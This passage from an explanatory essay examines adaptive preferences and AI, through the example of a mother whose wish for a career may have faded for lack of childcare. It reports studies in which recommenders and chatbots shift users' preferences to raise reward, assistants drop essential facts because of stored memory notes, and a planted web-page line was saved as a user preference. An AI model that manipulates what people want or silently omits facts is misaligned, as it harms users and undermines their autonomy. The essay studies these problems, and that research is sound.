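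Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters to explain their preferences. This might occasionally uncover a constraint, such as a nursery that closed, but raters may not know what shaped their tastes. A dataset that could reveal what shaped them would have to record what raters wanted, and what options they had, years before they compared two answers.

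## What changes when the system itself shapes preferences?

A job site that the parent joined before her child was born would have a record of what she clicked on years ago. That record could help trace the origins of her preference, but the site also chose which jobs she saw, so it may have helped cause the preference it recorded.

Suppose she joins the site wanting a full-time career.

1. In a week when her child is ill, she clicks mostly on part-time jobs.
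2. The site's *recommender system*, the software that picks what each user sees, treats these clicks as a sign of her taste and fills her page with part-time jobs.
3. She sees so few full-time jobs that she assumes there are hardly any, and slowly loses interest in them. She clicks on more part-time jobs, which seems to confirm the recommender's guess.

The guess is now right, but partly because the site acted on it. Her clicks might look much the same even if she had never lost interest in a career, because her page offers little else to click on.

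*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) found the second step on a real platform. A temporary campaign changed what users did, the recommender learned from their behaviour, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The study attributes this to the recommender's learning rather than to persuasion alone, so the result is better evidence of a change in the system than of a change in the users.

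There is more direct evidence that AI systems can change what people want. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or a chatbot, and were then randomly assigned to one. Five minutes with the chatbot made people more willing to choose a chatbot next time, even if they had first asked for a human. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations with an AI shifted preferences away from humans and towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal.

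Someone who talks to a chatbot because no friend is available is making a constrained choice, and these results suggest how that choice could become a preference. The preference need not be adaptive, because it could come from learning. People who had wanted a human did not rate the chatbot's support as better than a human's, but they may have found it better than they expected.

Conversations may also affect broader values. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), an experiment with 200 adults, reports that a brief chat with a language model temporarily shifted their priorities towards personal concerns. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used eight five-minute conversations and followed up with participants two weeks later.

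### Switching the algorithm off

A platform might try to measure its influence on someone by turning its recommender off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, show why this can fail. In 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of the social network X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for about seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off for people who had been using the algorithmic feed had no comparable effect.

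Part of the reason seems to be that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. The two groups had also been using different feeds before the experiment, so they may have differed in how easily a feed could sway them. Still, the result illustrates why turning the algorithm off today doesn't show what users would believe if they had never used it, just as asking what a parent would want if childcare became affordable today doesn't show what she would want if it always had been.

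### Estimating the other past

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to answer the second kind of question in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They asked what a particular user would prefer if a platform had followed a different *policy*, or rule for choosing what to show, from the start.

In their model, a user's preferences at step *t* are a list of numbers, *u*ₜ, which gives a value to every item the platform could show. The preferences are part of a larger hidden state, *z*ₜ, which includes anything else that affects the user's later behaviour, such as what she expects to see next. At each step:

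- the platform's policy, π, uses her history to choose a list of items, *s*ₜ;
- she picks an item, *x*ₜ, with probabilities that depend on the list and her preferences;
- her hidden state changes to *z*ₜ₊₁, with probabilities that depend on *z*ₜ and *s*ₜ.

Statisticians call this a *non-homogeneous hidden Markov model*. The platform records the lists it shows and the choices users make, but it has no record of the hidden state. The probability of each change in that state depends on what the platform shows.

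To estimate the alternative past, the method works out what her hidden state probably was at the start, using everything she later saw and chose. It then replaces π with another policy, π′, and runs the model forward from that starting point. These steps closely resemble Pearl's abduction, action and prediction. In symbols,

P(*z*ₜ under π′ | her record) = Σ P(*z*ₜ under π′ | *z*₀) × P(*z*₀ | her record),

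where the sum covers every possible starting state *z*₀.

Suppose the parent now prefers part-time work, and her record makes it 80% likely that she joined the job site wanting a career. Of the people who join wanting a career, 60% stop wanting one on this site, but only 10% would stop on a site that showed an even mix of jobs. People who join wanting short hours still want them on either site. The formula then gives a 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% chance that she would want a career today if the site had always shown an even mix.

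This figure is less certain than it looks. The 10% risk of losing the wish on the even-handed site is an average over everyone who started out wanting a career. If she was one of them, we also know that she lost the wish on the real site. If everyone who would lose it on the even-handed site would also lose it on the real one, her risk is 10 in 60. If nobody would lose it on both, her risk is zero. The true answer could be anywhere from 67% to 80%. The formula gives a single figure by assuming that, for people with the same starting state, chance events on one site are unrelated to what would have happened on the other. Randomly assigning people to the two sites could not test this assumption, because nobody would use both from the start.

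A real platform also wouldn't know how hidden states change. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained one neural network to estimate users' initial preferences from their later choices, and a second to reconstruct the users' histories from that estimate. The second network can then simulate the same user under a new policy. This loses some information because the first network estimates only the initial preferences, not the rest of the starting state.

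### A test on simulated users

Nobody can look up a real person's true preferences, so the researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose preferences were directions on a circle. These users were designed to have adaptive preferences, meaning that at each step they tended to move towards preferences they expected the feed to satisfy more easily. The researchers also made users' choices more predictable in some parts of the circle, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving users there. The data consisted of 10,000 ten-step histories, 7,500 of which were used for training.

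The researchers compared three recommenders. The first maximised engagement at the next step, and the second used reinforcement learning to maximise it over the long term. The third also planned for the long term, but its training rewarded it for choosing items that would suit two other sets of preferences: those the user started with, and those the user would have developed with a random feed, which stood in for having no recommender. The table shows how well each recommender's items suited each set of preferences, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories.

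| Recommender | User's preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences with a random feed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, with the two extra goals | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender achieved the most engagement by moving users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. Its recommendations were worth roughly nothing when judged by the users' initial preferences. The extra goals prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%.

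As expected, the third recommender had the highest total, since it was trained to maximize that total. These figures come from training with full access to the simulated users. When the researchers trained the long-term recommenders using only the learned model of users, the true totals were 15.52 with the extra goals and 3.36 without them. The learned model's estimate of the second total was too high, at 7.17, but it still ranked the two recommenders correctly.

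Estimates of the alternative past were somewhat less accurate than the method's other predictions. They also depend on demanding assumptions. The researchers must already know how preferences lead to choices, although a poor fit to users' choices can reveal some mistakes. Even then, different beliefs about a user's preferences can predict the same choices. The platform's records should also come from a variety of policies. If a job site has only ever shown mothers part-time jobs, researchers can't learn from its records how they would have responded to anything else.

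The method also uses "preference" to mean whatever currently drives a person's choices, which may differ from what she wants in the long run. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that research on recommender systems generally lacks a coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. Even a perfect estimate of what the parent would click on another site would not show which site was better for her.

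### Which version of the person should count?

If a system can change what a person wants, its designers have to decide whether it should serve her present, past or future wishes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) formalizes this problem. Reinforcement learning usually represents a task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of the possible situations and actions, the probabilities of moving between situations, and one fixed reward function. The paper's *dynamic reward* version adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, *R*_θ, and the system's actions can change θ.

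In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or leave him alone. Bob dislikes the theories, so showing them scores −100 the first time. But this turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing scores +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, three steps of conspiracy theories total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that adds up his reactions at each moment does best by converting him. The best strategy changes if a different version of Bob judges the results.

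| Whose judgment counts | Training practice it resembles | Best strategy with Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Recommenders trained for long-term engagement | Convert him, if there are at least three steps |
| Bob at the start | Learning a reward model once, then training a system on it | Leave him alone, but keep him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
| Bob at the end | Training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers | Convert him, even if there is only one step |
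| Every possible Bob | None of these | Leave him alone |

The second row shows how training can lock in a preference. If Bob started as a conspiracy theorist and later lost interest, the best strategy would be to win him back. Updating the reward model might not help, because he would ask for more of the same as long as he remained a conspiracy theorist. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) simulates a similar mechanism, in which each assistant pulls its user's values towards its stored record of them. Suppose the parent's interest in a career has risen from 2 to 6 out of 10, but her assistant still uses the old figure. A pull of 10% of the gap would lower her interest to 5.6. The simulation assumes this pull, so it isn't evidence that real assistants have this effect.

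Making the system plan less far ahead does not reliably solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of cases in which preferences can change only once and cannot change back. They prove that a system that adds up moment-by-moment rewards will have an incentive to cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the change leads to a higher average reward than it could otherwise get. A system that plans only one step ahead may avoid this, but it may also use misleading headlines because it ignores the later loss of trust.

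The researchers compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each. Their most cautious proposal, in the last row of the table, allows a system to act only in ways that every possible version of the person considers at least as good as doing nothing. When those versions disagree strongly, this may rule out everything except doing nothing.

They also point out that the influence can seem welcome in a different story with the same mathematics. Suppose the system plays Bob opera, which bores him at first and later delights him. Fewer people would object to that. A reward function can record that the parent changed, and how much she now likes her life, without showing whether she discovered that she likes it or resigned herself to it.

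These results identify which behaviour would earn the most reward in small invented examples, where the researchers know exactly how people change. They show that some training goals can reward influencing people, but they don't measure how often deployed systems learn to do so. Each goal also only approximately matches a real training method.

### When people change their answers anyway

A person's answers can change without an outside cause. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, including the same six shown twice each time. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks, answers to the same comparison changed around 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult.

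The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to see whether the weight the person gave to the patients' characteristics changed between sessions. They then trained AI models to predict people's choices. The AI models' error rate was 5 to 16 percentage points higher, depending on the type of model, for people whose answers and weightings were both relatively unstable than for people who were stable in both.

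Some participants relied on fewer characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. An AI system should probably ignore changes caused by fatigue and follow those caused by learning, but both could produce the same choices. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers also need to learn people's reasons. Their study lasted two weeks at most, and the participants were not medical professionals making real decisions. But it suggests that some of the parent's clicks will change regardless of what a job site shows her, so the site should not attribute every change to its recommender.

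### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran propose treating this as a control problem, much as an engineer keeps a changing system within safe limits. In their Constructive Alignment framework, the world, a person's beliefs and her preferences all change together. Her preferences have layers, from passing wants to practical goals, identity and lasting values. The system affects all of these through its actions and through the design of the interaction, such as how it words a question.

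They suggest five limits on how a system may pursue someone's well-being. The system should not create too much conflict between the layers of her preferences, lead her into a life she later rejects, change her preferences too much, or make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The limit on changing preferences uses a comparison like the one in the 2022 work on recommenders. It measures the distance between the parent's expected preferences with the system and her expected preferences under a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention. This distance must stay below a cap at every step, and its sum over time must stay within a budget. Because the formula compares averages, an assistant that was equally likely to push her strongly towards a career or strongly away from one could satisfy this limit. The limit on lives she later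 rejects relies on her final preferences, so taken alone it has the same problem as letting Bob judge at the end.

Constructive Alignment is so far only a proposal. Kanwal and Tran report no experiments and do not settle how to measure the distance, how large the budget should be, or which baseline to use. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is not enough when a person's preferences already reflect structural harm.

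The parent is in this situation if the lack of childcare wore away her wish for a career. She would go on wanting part-time work without the assistant, so an assistant that left this preference alone would use none of its budget, while one that revived her ambition by telling her about a childcare subsidy would use some. The random feed in the 2022 simulation would have a similar limitation on a job site, because it would remove the recommender's influence but the jobs would still come from a town without an affordable nursery.

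A platform can learn how its policies affect people by varying those policies and recording the results, but it cannot vary the law, a family's income or how a girl's parents brought her up. It could ask users about their pasts, but comparing users from poor and rich families would face the same confounders as comparing towns with and without nurseries. The parent's record on the job site begins on the day she joined, so any earlier effects of her childhood and her town on her preferences are part of the starting state, *z*₀. The method can estimate that state, but the site's records contain nothing about how it formed.

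## Can a language model work out why a user wants something?

Like the job site, a language model has no record of the parent's earlier life, but it has learned from a great deal of writing about how circumstances shape what people want. If she tells an assistant built on such a model that she would prefer part-time work near home, the assistant can easily suggest that nursery fees are the reason. Whether that suggestion is useful depends on which of three abilities produced it.

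An assistant may be able to compute an answer from a causal model that someone gives it. For example, the earlier formula describes how the parent's preference depends on afternoons with her child and repeated disappointment, so the assistant only needs arithmetic to work out what she would want without the disappointment. It may also be able to propose a causal model, such as one in which fees kept her at home until her ambition faded. But to know which causal model is true of her, it needs evidence about her, and a two-line request may not contain any. Better language models can improve at computing and proposing without gaining any of that evidence.

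### When someone supplies the story

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to computing in *METER*, but with words instead of numbers. They collected 4,145 short passages, largely from Wikipedia and the news, and wrote three multiple-choice questions about each. In their example, a hospital report describes a man whose heart muscle died over four hours while a blocked artery went untreated. The questions are what cut off the blood to his heart, what would happen if doctors reopened the artery, and whether less muscle would have died if they had found the blockage sooner. The passage contains enough information to answer all three.

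| | Stated cause | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Next (Thinking) | 90.4% | 77.5% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 78.0% | 67.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.2% | 78.2% | 62.1% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

Guessing would score 20%. Li and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Flash and other versions of Qwen3, and accuracy fell from left to right for every model. Showing Gemini 3 Pro worked examples raised its counterfactual score to 77.5%. The human scores come from only five students who answered 100 sets of questions, but the small sample can't explain a gap of 18 points.

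When Gemini 3 Flash got a stated cause wrong, it most often picked a true but irrelevant fact from the passage. On counterfactuals, about half of its wrong answers were claims that the passage did not support. An assistant that made similar errors might overlook the parent's remark that she turned down a full-time job before her child was born, and base its answer on what usually happens to mothers.

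Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark automatically, but the marks don't show how a model chose its answers. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, warn that models may find shortcuts in the wording of the options. The three kinds of question were also prepared differently. People had already annotated the stated causes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the other answers, which people then edited. Poor drafting probably doesn't explain much of the decline, since the students still got over 90% of the questions right.

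Developers can train language models to reason better about causes. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had language models write causal models as computer programs, with nonsense words as variable names. Running a program gives the correct answer to any what-if question about it, so the researchers could generate as much practice material as they liked. Training on this material improved the models' causal reasoning about medical problems they had not seen. A model trained this way still needs someone to tell it how the parent's circumstances affected her.

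### When the model supplies the story

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave models much less to work with. Its benchmark, WhatIfBench, has 220 open questions, such as how the world would differ if smartphones had never caught on. The model has to find the mechanisms itself and explain how one change leads to another. Science and technology account for 113 of the questions, history and society for 79, and a mix of the two for 28.

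Such questions have no single right answer, so another model, GPT-5.4, marked the answers in two ways. It split each answer into claims and the causal links between them, and counted how many of those links the answer itself clearly supported. It also scored how well the answer covered the points a good answer to that question should include, such as the main mechanisms and the uncertainties. The final score is the average of the two scores over all 220 questions.

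| Model | Links: science | Links: society | Coverage: science | Coverage: society | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8 | 57.4 | 64.0 | 62.0 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.1 | 57.7 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.4 | 52.3 | 53.8 | 50.6 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.4 | 49.5 | 55.8 | 52.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 64.9 | 49.4 | 48.3 | 43.2 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 57.7 | 49.6 | 52.2 | 46.9 | 52.0 |

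All six models scored lower on questions about society than on questions about science, by both measures. The same models scored 77–86% on CounterBench, an older test that spells out the causal rules, so they are considerably better at following a causal model than at building one, though the two scales are not strictly comparable. The weakness on social questions may depend partly on how the question is asked. With a prompt designed to encourage causal reasoning, GPT-5.5's score for links rose from 57.4 to 68.3 on society but fell from 72.8 to 64.0 on science.

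GPT-5.4's marks agreed fairly well with people's, with a correlation of 0.83 compared with 0.94 between people. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked the six models in the same order when it did the marking. But Wang and colleagues stress that the score for links measures whether an answer is coherent, not whether it is true. An answer could get full marks for its links by explaining that years without childcare brought the parent repeated disappointments, and that these gradually made her stop wanting a career, even if she had never wanted a career.

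Stronger models have come out since both tests and may well do better. A model that was better at coming up with plausible explanations would be more useful to the parent because it could ask her about more of them, but it would also be more convincing when it was wrong.

Models may infer causes too readily. Zhao and colleagues describe a 2023 evaluation in which GPT models often reported a causal link between two events that had none. One possible reason is that writers often mention that one thing led to another, but seldom mention that two things were unrelated. If the parent mentions a small child and a part-time job in the same message, a model with this bias will tend to connect them. Some Qwen models make the opposite error, answering that there is too little information when the text contains enough.

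Models may also tend to attribute what happens to people either to the people themselves or to their circumstances. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) found that when three models explained people's successes and failures, the larger ones favored internal causes, such as effort, while the smallest relied more on external causes, such as luck. The explanations also differed between men and women. Three models are too few to show that size was the reason, and explaining why someone succeeded is different from explaining why they want something. Still, a model that favors internal causes would be more likely to conclude that the parent just likes short hours.

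### What she said and what the averages add

Suppose the parent writes only that she prefers part-time work near home and would like help finding some. An assistant could draw several conclusions, each based less on information about her than the one before.

| Conclusion | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| She wants a part-time job near home | Her words |
| She has a young child | What is common among people who make this request |
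| She can't afford childcare | What is common among parents of young children |
| She would work full-time if childcare were free | What such parents usually do, plus a theory about why |
| She would want a career today if childcare had always been affordable | A theory about a past she did not have |

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reviews evidence that language models infer users' backgrounds from small clues in a prompt and adjust their answers to match, sometimes by relying on stereotypes about race, gender, age or income.

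Even accurate averages can be wrong about individuals. Suppose 70 of every 100 people who send this message would work full-time if childcare were free. An assistant that assumes this about everyone will be right about 70 of them. If it instead guessed at random, saying "full-time" for 70% of people and "part-time" for 30%, it would be right about only 58 on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). Training that rewards accuracy therefore favours treating all 100 alike. The assistant will then be wrong about all 30 who want part-time work, and a more precise average would not change that.

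*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this pull towards the average. The researchers asked seven models to predict how each of 1,000 people had answered 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and priorities. The models had either no information about the person or a short profile with details such as age, education and occupation.

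The profile raised the average correlation between GPT-5.1's predictions and people's real answers from 0.58 to 0.61. But about 81% of the time, the predictions were closer to the middle of the person's demographic group than the person's own answers. The researchers estimate that answers from another member of the same group would be closer to the middle about 50% of the time. Five of the seven models became more accurate with a profile, and the predictions of all five were closer to the middle more than 50% of the time.

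Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping, which fairly describes the result, but the reasoning isn't necessarily bad. A forecaster who knows only someone's age, education and job can do little better than guess near the middle of the group. The mistake would be to treat that guess as knowledge of the person, for example by leaving full-time jobs out of the parent's results because most women like her don't apply for them.

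People reveal more of themselves when they talk, but GPT-5.1's predictions became less accurate when Zhong and colleagues replaced the profiles with conversations about careers or investments. The correlations were 0.54 and 0.57, slightly worse than with no information at all, though only 32% of the predictions were closer to the group's middle than the person's own answers were. GPT-5 had written the users' side of these conversations from the same profiles, so they contained little about the individual. In a smaller check with 80 real conversations, the predictions of three out of four models moved away from the middle of the group, but not necessarily towards the person.

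Even when a user states a preference clearly, a model may give more weight to the norms of the user's group. *Whose Norms?* (2026) gave models scenarios in which a personal preference conflicted with a cultural norm, and on average they upheld the preference in about 24% of decisions. The rate was almost the same for strong preferences (23.5%) as for preferences about something minor (24.4%). A mother from a place where mothers usually stay at home could say plainly that she wants a full-time job and still get advice about family obligations.

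### Telling the assistant or showing it

An assistant that acts for someone could work from what she says she wants or from what she has chosen before. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two. In the study, 267 American adults each made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them. They next made 13 new choices, which Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict.

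| What Claude knew about the person | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Their written instructions | 71% |
| Their 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| A description that Claude wrote from those choices | 73% |

Two earlier choices could be enough to do as well as the written instructions, provided the choices were not too easy. The participants seem to have had trouble putting their preferences into words, because a description that Claude wrote did about as well as the choices themselves. They were also poor judges of which method suited them. Of the people who did better with one method, only 56% picked it, which is not clearly better than chance.

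With no information about the person, Claude got 65% right from general knowledge of how people choose. Giving it 13 of the person's real choices raised its accuracy by only nine points.

The result is good evidence that choices can be a better guide than instructions, but only where people are free to choose, as the participants were between the two lotteries. The parent made her choices in years when a nursery cost £1,400 a month, so an assistant that learned from them would predict part-time work even after the nursery became free. If she is making a constrained choice, her words could be the better guide, because she can say that she would work full-time if it weren't for the fees. If her preference has adapted to the fees, her words and choices will agree, and neither will show that it has adapted.

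Ellis and Huang gave the agents both instructions and earlier choices. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Assistants built on different models could therefore give the parent different advice from the same facts.

### What the assistant remembers

Many assistants save notes about their users and consult them in later conversations. If a parent says she would prefer part-time work until she can afford a nursery, the assistant might save "prefers part-time work". The note would be accurate but would omit the only reason she gave.

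In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) studied how such notes alter later answers, using 100 everyday decisions, each with a few facts the user must know. For example, someone with an attached garage asks where to put a generator out of the rain, and needs a warning about carbon monoxide. Cahyono changed only what the assistant remembered about the user and had two other models check whether the answers still included the essential facts.

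| Model | Answers missing an essential fact, with neutral memory | With "prefers short, simple answers" in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

With the preference in memory, between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. The stored preference also made some models more likely to decide for the user. On questions that depend on personal priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy, Gemini picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 38% of answers and DeepSeek in 33%. With neutral memory, no model did so more than 3% of the time.

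The notes need not come from a stated preference. In another part of the study, a user remarked during an unrelated chat, such as one about organising a garage, that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. Three models recorded this in every case, GPT-6 Luna in 99% and Claude Haiku in 78%. One of Luna's notes turned the remark into a general trait and advised using gentle language. Four of the five models then left out essential facts more often than they did with neutral memory. But some of that increase came from having had an earlier chat at all. Compared with the same chat without the remark, only DeepSeek clearly got worse. (Some models even saved a preference that had come from a line planted in a web page.)

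These notes were about how people like to receive information, not about jobs, and Cahyono did not show that they led anyone to make a worse decision. When GPT-6 Luna played the user, it mostly filled the gaps from its own knowledge, which a parent who had never heard of a childcare subsidy could not do. If a free nursery opened next year, an assistant that remembered only "prefers part-time work" might not mention it, and the parent would have no way of noticing the omission.

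### Why there is no answer key

Nobody seems to have published a test of language models on cases of adaptive preference, or of consent given only for lack of alternatives. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) comes nearest. It presents 7,639 questions about how much responsibility or blame people deserve for bad outcomes. The questions vary five factors, including whether the person acted freely or under coercion, authority or situational pressure. Of the 32 models tested, Grok 4.3 did best, choosing the same one of four levels of responsibility or blame as two psychologists 58% of the time.

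A model could answer all of those questions correctly and still miss an adaptive preference. In this test, an action is less than voluntary if the person is under pressure when they act. A parent who would turn down a free nursery place is under no such pressure, so she would probably count as acting freely.

Other tests come close. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) had eight models judge consent obtained by lying, and seven reproduced a surprising pattern in people's judgments. But lies leave a person with false beliefs about an option, while the parent's beliefs may all be true. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) tests whether models can infer, remember and follow users' preferences over long conversations. It pairs each preference with a later request, which a model can satisfy without knowing where the preference came from.

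To test or train a model on the origins of preferences, developers would need many requests labelled with their true histories. METER could check each answer against the passage. Yu and colleagues wanted to know how closely models match human judgments, so they could treat the psychologists' verdicts as correct, and they kept only the questions on which both psychologists agreed. Agreement would prove much less about why the parent made her request. If two psychologists read her message and concluded that her ambition had faded, they might agree only because they share an assumption about mothers, and a model trained on their labels would learn that assumption.

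Her own explanation would be a better label, but she may not know what shaped her preference. Researchers also can't observe what she would have wanted if she had had childcare. Even a lottery for nursery places usually gives only a range of probabilities for what she would have wanted.

Astorga and colleagues get around the shortage of labels by simulating causal systems, and a developer could simulate parents in the same way. The developer would know why each simulated parent wanted part-time work, because the developer's own program would have caused that preference. But the developer would also have decided how many parents become discouraged and what they say when they do. A model trained on these parents would learn the developer's theory and could apply it to real parents with high confidence.

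Labels for constrained choices are easier to collect. If a free nursery opened, a developer could record which parents who had asked for part-time work now applied for full-time jobs, and train a model to recognise requests like theirs. The parents who still wanted part-time work would all get the same label, whether they had always wanted short hours or had once wanted a career.

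## What should a system do when it cannot tell?

The parent wants an answer today, even if no one can work out how her preference formed. An assistant could respond in four ways.

| Response | What the parent would see |
|---|---|
| Do as she asks | Part-time vacancies near her home |
| Do as she asks and mention other options | The same vacancies, plus a line about a childcare subsidy and an employer with its own nursery |
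| Ask about her circumstances first | A question, such as whether she would want longer hours if childcare were free |
| Act on what she would supposedly want otherwise | Mostly full-time vacancies |

The best response depends on how likely it is that her preference has adapted, and on how bad each possible mistake would be.

### Putting numbers on the mistakes

Suppose overriding a preference that had not adapted does 10 points of harm, and taking an adapted preference at face value does 4. Mentioning other options does 1 point of harm whether or not the preference had adapted, because it takes up the parent's time and may irritate her.

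| Response | Cost if her preference adapted | Cost if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Do as she asks | 4 | 0 |
| Mention other options | 1 | 1 |
| Override her | 0 | 10 |

If *p* is the probability that her preference adapted, the expected loss is 4*p* from doing only as she asks, 10(1 − *p*) from overriding her, and 1 from mentioning other options. Mentioning other options is therefore better than doing only as she asks when *p* is above 25% (4*p* > 1), and better than overriding her when *p* is below 90% (10(1 − *p*) > 1).

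Because that range is so wide, the assistant needs only a rough estimate. In the earlier example, the lottery and the survey together put the chance that the lack of childcare had changed a parent's preference between 37.5% and 62.5%. If we count every such change as adaptation, mentioning other options is best anywhere between those two figures.

Asking a question is worthwhile only if some answer would change what the assistant does. Suppose it thinks adaptation is 50% likely, and asks whether she turned down a full-time job before her child was born. On the earlier figures, half of such parents would say yes, which lowers the probability to 20%, and half would say no, which raises it to 80%. After a yes, the assistant should do as she asks, with an expected loss of 0.8. After a no, it should still mention other options, with a loss of 1. The average is 0.9, only 0.1 less than without asking,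 so the question isn't worth asking if it bothers her more than that.

Asking about fees is more useful if her choice may be constrained, but mentioning the subsidy would also help her and wouldn't require her to explain her finances.

### Where the costs come from

Suppose *m* is the loss from mentioning other options, *d* the loss from wrongly taking the user at face value, and *o* the loss from wrongly overriding her. If *p* is the probability that taking her at face value is wrong, then mentioning other options has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between *m*/*d* and 1 − *m*/*o*.

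| Change to the original costs | Range in which mentioning other options is best |
|---|---|
| None | 25% to 90% |
| Wrongly taking her at face value costs 2, not 4 | 50% to 90% |
| Wrongly overriding her costs 40, not 10 | 25% to 97.5% |
| Mentioning other options costs 2, not 1 | 50% to 80% |
| Mentioning other options costs 3, not 1 | None |

Researchers could measure how much unwanted suggestions annoy parents, or how much a missed subsidy costs them, but they could not learn from such data whether insulting one parent is worse than another losing a career. The libertarian who thinks nobody owed the parent a nursery might put the harm of taking her at face value below 1, in which case mentioning other options would never be worthwhile. The egalitarian might put it at 20, and the assistant should then mention them even if adaptation is only 6% likely.

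The zero for overriding an adapted preference is the hardest number to defend. The parent would have wanted a full-time career if childcare had been affordable, but it still isn't. On the earlier figures, steering her into a full-time job would cost her £300 a month, even if the assistant had guessed her history correctly. If the zero is changed to 1 or more, overriding her preference is never better than mentioning other options, however certain the assistant is.

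The loss assigned to mentioning other options may also be too low. A parent who no longer wants a career will probably ignore the subsidy, so much of the harm of taking her at face value would remain. If the loss from mentioning it is 3 when her preference has adapted, and the other losses stay the same, mentioning it is best only when the probability that her preference has adapted is between 50% and 75%. Mentioning it is easier to justify for parents whose choice is constrained or who are mistaken about their options, because the information could change what they do.

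### Should the assistant take her at her word?

An assistant that overrides people's requests will insult those who always wanted what they asked for, and it may hide a person's best option. Finding out more could require the kind of prying Enoch warns against. A parent who asks for vacancies has not agreed to answer questions about her marriage, and the assistant may store her answers.

Enoch adds that a rule protecting people's choices can sensibly be broader than the reason behind it. A rule against overriding users would protect some preferences shaped by injustice, but an assistant that tried to make exceptions would often make them for the wrong people.

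Yet Enoch thinks some preferences deserve less protection than others. If injustice has made a preference less autonomous, one reason for leaving the person alone becomes weaker and may disappear. He calls this a "dangerous conclusion" and limits it, because interference often does harm and the person still has a claim to make the final decision. He leaves open how much weight that claim should have.

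Enoch finds the point easier to see when we are deciding whether to help someone than when we are deciding whether to interfere. We have some reason to help a friend with a slightly foolish project because it is the friend's own. Enoch thinks we have less reason to help if the friend wants the project only because of injustices he has suffered. The parent is also asking for help, so an assistant may have less reason to serve her preference if injustice produced it. But she also needs a wage, and withholding the vacancies would not make her freer.

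A parent's loss of a wish also doesn't give others a reason to act as if she still had it. Enoch asks whether we should fetch the grapes for the fox if we easily could. Perhaps we should, because the fox might enjoy them, but Enoch thinks we can no longer give the fox's preference as our reason. Similarly, an assistant could tell the parent about full-time work because she might like it, without pretending that she really wants it.

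The strongest argument against simple deference is that its effects add up when an assistant answers thousands of such requests. If it sends every parent only part-time vacancies, employers will receive few full-time applications from parents, and the council may see no demand for a nursery. Each answer could be reasonable for the parent who receives it, but together they could help keep the constraint in place. The decision example leaves out this effect because it covers only one parent at a time.

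Enoch's account of consent suggests a partial remedy. Someone who chooses the best of several bad options has consented to that option over the others, but not to having only those options. The assistant can therefore help a parent find part-time work without its developer or the council treating her request as evidence that she doesn't mind the lack of childcare.

### What other people make of such choices

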